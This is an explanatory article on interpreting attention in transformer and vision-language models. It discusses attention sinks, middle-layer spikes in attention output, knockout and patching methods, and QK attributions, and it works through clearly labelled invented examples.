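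This makes it hard to interpret another experiment by Shanbhag and colleagues. They ranked heads in PaliGemma-3B by their average attention to image tokens and removed the highest-ranked ones. Another model judged 83% of captions accurate with all heads in place, 78% with ten removed and 66% with twenty removed. Accuracy on the question-answering task was 68%, 72% and 68% in the same three conditions. The drop in caption accuracy suggests that some of these heads carry useful visual information, but question-answering accuracy did not fall below its starting level. Ranking by attention weight may have selected heads with visual sinks along with heads that take information from the image.

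### When the model reads the image

Shanbhag and colleagues conclude that the model processes text first and retrieves the image mainly in its last layers. Part of their evidence is that the final token's attention to the image in PaliGemma-3B peaks at layer 16 (numbered from 0 to 17). The paper defines this measure as the total attention on all image tokens, so the image and text values should add up to 1, but the image peak is only 0.0013 and attention to text never exceeds 0.0061. The values can't be averages over the image tokens either, because 1,024 tokens with an average weight of 0.0013 would receive more than 100% of the attention. The curve's shape may still be right, but it doesn't show how much the model uses the image.

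Shanbhag and colleagues' patching results also fit the idea that text tokens collect visual information before the last layers. Replacing image states in the last three layers of PaliGemma-3B with states from layers 2–4 changed the output distribution by only 0.20 on average, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. Replacing text states changed it by 34.23. They take this to mean that image representations barely change with depth, but the result would be the same if the text tokens no longer depended on the image states by then. Putting the early image states into the middle layers caused a larger change, 0.89. A separate test with broader layer ranges produced almost no change in either half of the model, so the evidence is mixed.

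Attention knockout tests this more directly because it can block attention from the text to the image. *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) adapted the method, which Geva and colleagues used to study factual recall, to connections between the image, the question and the last token.

*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) combines knockout with an intervention that makes image tokens skip a group of layers. If skipping the layers hurts performance but blocking text tokens from attending to image tokens there doesn't, those layers are processing the image without yet passing information to the text tokens. Layers 6–12 of the OneVision model show this pattern. In LLaVA, image processing and transfer to the text happen together in the same layers.

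The paper locates the transfer mainly in the intermediate layers and reports similar results for additional models. This is stronger evidence for useful middle-layer attention than a plot of output lengths or attention weights, since blocking a sink that carried no information would do little harm. The paper also shows why the early layers shouldn't be assumed to do nothing for images. But the layer-skipping test removes attention and the MLP together, so it can't show that MLPs do the early image processing.

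When text tokens skip only a few of the early layers, performance on language tasks falls close to chance. Image tokens bypass much of this early linguistic processing, having already passed through a separate vision network. We therefore shouldn't expect image tokens in a vision-language model to have the same early MLP profile as words in a text model.

*What's in the Image?* separates two routes by which visual information can reach the answer, one directly from the image tokens and one through the question tokens. When the generated tokens couldn't attend to the image, the model could still describe some of it, with an F1 score of 0.4 (1 is perfect), because the question tokens had attended to the image and the generated tokens could attend to the question. When the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, the description failed completely, even though the generated tokens could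 still attend to the image directly.

Tracking only the last token's attention to the image can therefore miss an important transfer. A model may copy information from the image into the question tokens in the middle layers, and the last token may attend to those tokens later. That later step would look like attention to text, although the information came from the image.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) reports a pattern consistent with this. Across six tasks in LLaVA-1.5-7B, information about the answer that is available only from the visual representations declines with depth, while information available only from the language representations rises sharply in the late layers. The researchers also blocked attention from the question to the image in all 32 layers of LLaVA-1.6-7B. This can test whether the connection matters, but finding the depth of the transfer requires blocking a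 few layers at a time.

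## How to tell what a middle-layer spike is

In an invented example, a 32-layer model processes a prompt of 500 tokens. At each layer, we average the length of the attention output vector over all the tokens. The average is about 4 in most layers but about 7 at layer 16. Attention may be fetching information at that depth, but the rise could also have several other causes.

### What each explanation predicts

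The rise could come from heads that fetch content, from attention sinks, from how we averaged or scaled the numbers, or from a different type of attention in that layer. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two kinds of sink in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. An idle sink lets a head add almost nothing, while a broadcast sink adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it. The table below has a row for each kind.

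| Explanation | Attention weights | Attention output | What should harm the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched content | High on relevant tokens | Varies with the context | Blocking attention to those tokens |
| Idle sink | High on one token, whatever the text | Short | Blocking attention to the sink, but not zeroing its value vector |
| Broadcast sink | High on one token | Ordinary length, same direction at every token | Blocking the sink or zeroing its value vector |
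| Averaging or scaling | No particular pattern | Higher in the mean but not the median, or in raw length but not relative to the stream | Nothing specific to that depth |
| Layer type | Change where the type of layer changes | Changes at the same layers | Depends on what the layer does |

Layer type and one of the other explanations can both be right. For example, a full-attention layer may fetch content that its neighbours can't reach.

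### The measure and the outliers

The first step is to write down exactly what rose. In the invented case, it is the raw length of the attention output, averaged over tokens. That rise is evidence against an idle sink, since idle heads should make the output shorter. Dividing by the length of the residual stream then shows whether the output only grew in proportion to the stream. Gradual growth of the stream would rarely explain a jump from 4 to 7 in one layer.

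Measures that split credit between attention and MLPs need the same care. *LIG* (Suzuki, Hino and Murata, 2026) splits credit in BERT-base by comparing each input with a neutral baseline. Whether the separate scores agreed with the whole layer's score depended mainly on the baseline chosen for attention.

Next, we look at the tokens one by one. Suppose that one token has an attention output of length 1,500 and the other 499 have outputs of length 4. The mean length is (1,500 + 499 × 4) / 500, or about 7. Without the one token, the mean is 4 and the spike disappears. The median is 4 with or without it. Attention writes a very large output at that token in layer 16, and the model may depend on it, but the typical token gets no more from attention in that layer than in others.

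Dropping only the first token isn't always enough. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports sinks that form in the middle layers and can be anywhere in the text. In DeepSeek-14B, tokens at positions such as 1,120 and 2,768 look ordinary until layer 22 of 48, where an MLP gives them very long vectors in nearly the same direction as the first token's. Attention to the first token is weakest at about the depth where these secondary sinks appear. So even in a plot that leaves out the first token, part of a middle-layer rise in attention could be going to uninformative tokens.

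Wong and colleagues searched for such tokens by looking for vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the first token's vector at the same layer. They found secondary sinks in several Qwen families but not in Llama 3.1 or CodeLlama.

### Weights and outputs

In another version of the invented case, all 500 outputs at layer 16 have lengths between 5 and 9, and the median is also 7, so the rise remains. The next test compares the heads' attention weights with what the heads write.

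Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tried 12 ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 language models. They zeroed the heads that each method picked and measured accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Picking heads by attention to the first token let them zero 4.6% of heads on average while keeping accuracy within 1% of normal. Using the best other method for each model let them zero 12.2%. This comparison favours the other methods, because it uses the best of the 11 for each model. But one of them, which measures the length of a head's output relative to the average in its layer, ranked among the top three methods in 13 of the 14 models.

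The two measures can also disagree about depth. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each to label 15% of the heads in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model as inactive. When they measured attention to the first token, the inactive heads on MMLU were mostly in later layers, with a peak above 60% in layer 23, but on PIQA more than half the heads in layer 3 were inactive. When they measured output length, the profile across layers was similar from one dataset to another. However, this second measure divides by the layer's average, so it ranks heads within a layer and can't show whether one layer writes more than another.

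A head with a strong sink can be idle only if the sink's value vector is short. Fesser and colleagues prove that

‖v‖ ≤ (δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

where v is the sink's value vector, measured in the same space as the head's output. The head gives the sink at least 1 − ε of its attention, its output is no longer than δ, and V is the length of the longest value vector. If a head at layer 16 gives the first token 95% of its attention, its output has length 0.1 at most and V is 4, then v can't be longer than about 0.32. A value vector of length 3 would rule out an idle head.

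Studies of several models support this prediction. According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), researchers have confirmed that sinks produce small value outputs in BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo. In the large vision model DINOv2-G, Fesser and colleagues found idle sinks mostly in the early-to-middle layers, with value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and sent almost the same update to every token.

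An output of ordinary length therefore doesn't prove that a head is fetching content. For layer 16, we can check what share of the 500 outputs' total squared length lies along one direction. If a broadcast sink produced the rise, the share would be nearly 100%. Suppose it is only 20%, which would mean the layer writes different things at different tokens.

### Blocking the sink and the content separately

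Long and varied outputs may still not affect the answer, so we have to intervene to find out. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a study of image generators, distinguishes two ways to intervene on a sink. One adds log(η), where η is between 0 and 1, to the sink's attention score before normalisation. This multiplies the sink's weight by η, after which all the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. The other leaves the weights alone and replaces the sink's value vector with zeros or an average.

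The difference matters a lot for an idle head. If the head gives the sink 95% of its attention, zeroing the sink's value vector leaves the other attention weights unchanged. Blocking attention to the sink multiplies those weights by 20, so the head adds 20 times as much from ordinary tokens. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* (2026) adds a third option, removing the whole head, but this also removes anything useful the head reads from other tokens.

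In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues tested, zeroing an idle sink's value vector changed the final representations very little, but blocking attention to the sink disrupted them. For broadcast sinks, both interventions were disruptive, but replacing the value vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect. The model used what broadcast sinks added, but most of it was the same for every image, so it wasn't fetched from the image.

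A similar replacement works for massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) set them to their average values in Llama 2 7B and 13B, and performance hardly changed. According to *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), this suggests that the values act like a fixed bias. The replacement removes prompt-specific variation but leaves the attention sink working.

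In an invented example, the prompt mentions halfway through that the spare key is in drawer twelve, and it ends with "The spare key is in drawer". We intervene on what the last token reads in layers 15–17 and record the loss, the negative natural logarithm of the right answer's probability.

| Change (invented figures) | Probability of "twelve" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Zero the first token's value vectors | 0.89 | 0.12 |
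| Block attention to the first token | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Block attention to "drawer twelve" | 0.12 | 2.12 |
| Block attention to two unrelated tokens | 0.89 | 0.12 |

The last token depends on information that attention brings from "drawer twelve" in these layers. Blocking attention to the first token also does some harm, but zeroing that token's value vectors doesn't, so the harm probably comes from the heads redirecting their attention to other tokens.

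### Changing the context

To test layer 16 alone, we change "twelve" to "forty" earlier in the prompt, keep the last token the same, and run the changed prompt. We then copy layer 16's attention output at the last token into the original run. If the model then answers "forty", that output carries the drawer number.

This explains the answer but not the spike, because the last token is only one of the 500 in the average. If its output shrank from 7 to 4 without the sentence about the drawer, the average would fall by only 0.006. To explain the spike, we have to repeat the knockout at many other tokens, blocking the relevant earlier words and measuring the loss on the next token. If the loss rises at most of them, and the outputs at layer 16 shrink when we remove the words they draw on, the spike reflects content fetched from earlier words.

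Matched prompts also help to separate useful contributions from constant ones. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) traces contributions backwards through GPT-2 small (12 layers, numbered from 0) on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", which should end in "Alice". In the control sentences, no name repeats. Attention heads in layers 2–6 that earlier work had tied to the task appeared among the traced contributors 30–70 percentage points less often in the controls. Components in layer 0 ranked highly in both sets.

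A contribution that remains when the task is removed probably works like a bias. This test is less decisive in layers 7–8. The contributions of the task's known heads fell by about 15 points there, but those of the strongest other components fell by as much as 19 points in some layers.

### Layer types, prompts and models

If layer 16 has full attention and its neighbours don't, the spike may simply result from where the designers put full attention, as in the hybrid models that Su and colleagues trained. The layer may still fetch content. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrids such as Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, retrieval accuracy rises sharply at one full-attention layer, which the paper calls the reader.

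Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention layers. Accuracy fell to 0% when they disabled attention in RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and it stayed near perfect when they kept only 15% of the heads. But *Who Asks, Who Answers* reports that removing the earliest linear-attention layer cuts retrieval accuracy to 5% or less, even with every full-attention layer in place. Early linear layers preserve token identity, and other linear layers help determine which entry the reader retrieves. A spike at the reader therefore shows where the content moves, but the layers that prepare for that step may be much earlier.

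Sinks in windowed layers can contribute substantially to the attention output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Zhang, Martin and colleagues, 2026) compares ten vision-language models. In four models with full attention throughout, image tokens acting as sinks held 29–77% of the attention to the image but supplied only 3–16% of the length of the attention output vector. In Gemma 4, most layers are windowed, and the question is often too far from the usual text sink to attend to it. A few image tokens act as sinks instead and dominate those layers' attention output. When the researchers shrank the image until the whole prompt fitted in the window, a third to a half of the question's attention in these layers moved back to the text.

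Window size can also affect the number of retrieval heads. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found that a hybrid with 2,048-token windows had noticeably fewer heads that attended strongly to a hidden fact than the other hybrids tested did.

We can also change the layer types of an ordinary model. *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (2026) restricted attention in every layer to a sliding window, then restored full attention in one layer at a time. The best-scoring layers were spread over early, middle and late depths, which is some evidence that long-range attention does not generally peak in the middle.

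Finally, we should repeat the measurements on other prompts and models. When Sun and colleagues varied only the learning rate between models, the share of heads with a sink ranged from 18.6% to 51.5%. Gates can change the kind of sink as well as the number. In a vision transformer that Fesser and colleagues trained, gates reduced idle sinks from 0.25 per image to none but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

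### Why a head attends where it does

Knockout can show that a head depends on the words "drawer twelve", but not why it attended to them instead of to another drawer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) addresses this question with "QK attributions", named after queries and keys.

Before normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the two tokens' vectors:

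score(q, k) = x_q · W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the token that attends, x_k is the stream at the token it might attend to, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. Kamath and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few "features", which ideally have a recognisable meaning. The score then becomes a sum over pairs of features:

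score(q, k) = Σ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢ · W gⱼ) + bias and error terms

The attending token has features fᵢ with strengths aᵢ, and the token it attends to has features gⱼ with strengths bⱼ. In the invented example, the largest term might pair a feature for "needs the location of a key" with one for "location of a key".

The method also calculates how much each head contributes to carrying a feature from one token to another. The calculation uses the value and output matrices as well as the attention weight, so a high weight on a sink doesn't by itself count as a large contribution.

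Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The important heads attend to names, and specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from what these heads use to match "Sally", without changing what the heads would copy from it, the model predicted generic aunt names. In a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, similar heads attended to a "correct answer" feature on the option "1945".

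QK attributions explain scores, but a head's attention weights depend on how the scores at all positions compare. A head may attend to "twelve" because the score there is high or because the first token's score is unusually low. The method computes scores at every position, but researchers must look for the important inhibitory effects by hand. The examples also ignore the effect of position, which matters if a text mentions two aunts. In the multiple-choice case, error terms hid most of how the "correct answer" feature arose. Since the method explains one prompt at a time, a few examples can't show the depth at which attention usually fetches content.

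### Where the tests can go wrong

Blocking a sink puts the model in a state that probably never occurred in training. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that completely removing the sink hurt performance, while moderately weakening it helped. Lowering η in steps is therefore better than testing only complete removal.

Zhang and colleagues tried a gentler intervention on visual sinks, changing only the part of each sink's key that points in the direction of the text sink's key. Accuracy changed by at most three percentage points in the four full-attention models with clear visual sinks. However, the attention went back to the text sink, which could still absorb unneeded attention. The result shows that these models can do without visual sinks, but they may still need a sink of some kind.

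Other heads can also compensate for a blocked one. In the "Aunt Sally" experiment, Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they needed fewer than half as many to get the same effect. If a knockout at layer 16 does little harm, we can repeat it with the later attention patterns frozen. A much larger effect would suggest that later heads had been compensating.

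One layer can contain both sink heads and fetching heads, so its average may describe neither. In DINOv2-L, Fesser and colleagues found heads with sinks on nearly 80% of images alongside heads that never had one. Testing heads separately helps, but even a single head may not be a natural unit. In preliminary experiments reported in *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a simplified substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. When they tied each feature to one head, the substitute usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that layers 4 and 10 shared features. Knocking out one head or one layer may therefore remove only part of the mechanism, so it is also useful to test blocking groups of heads across several layers.
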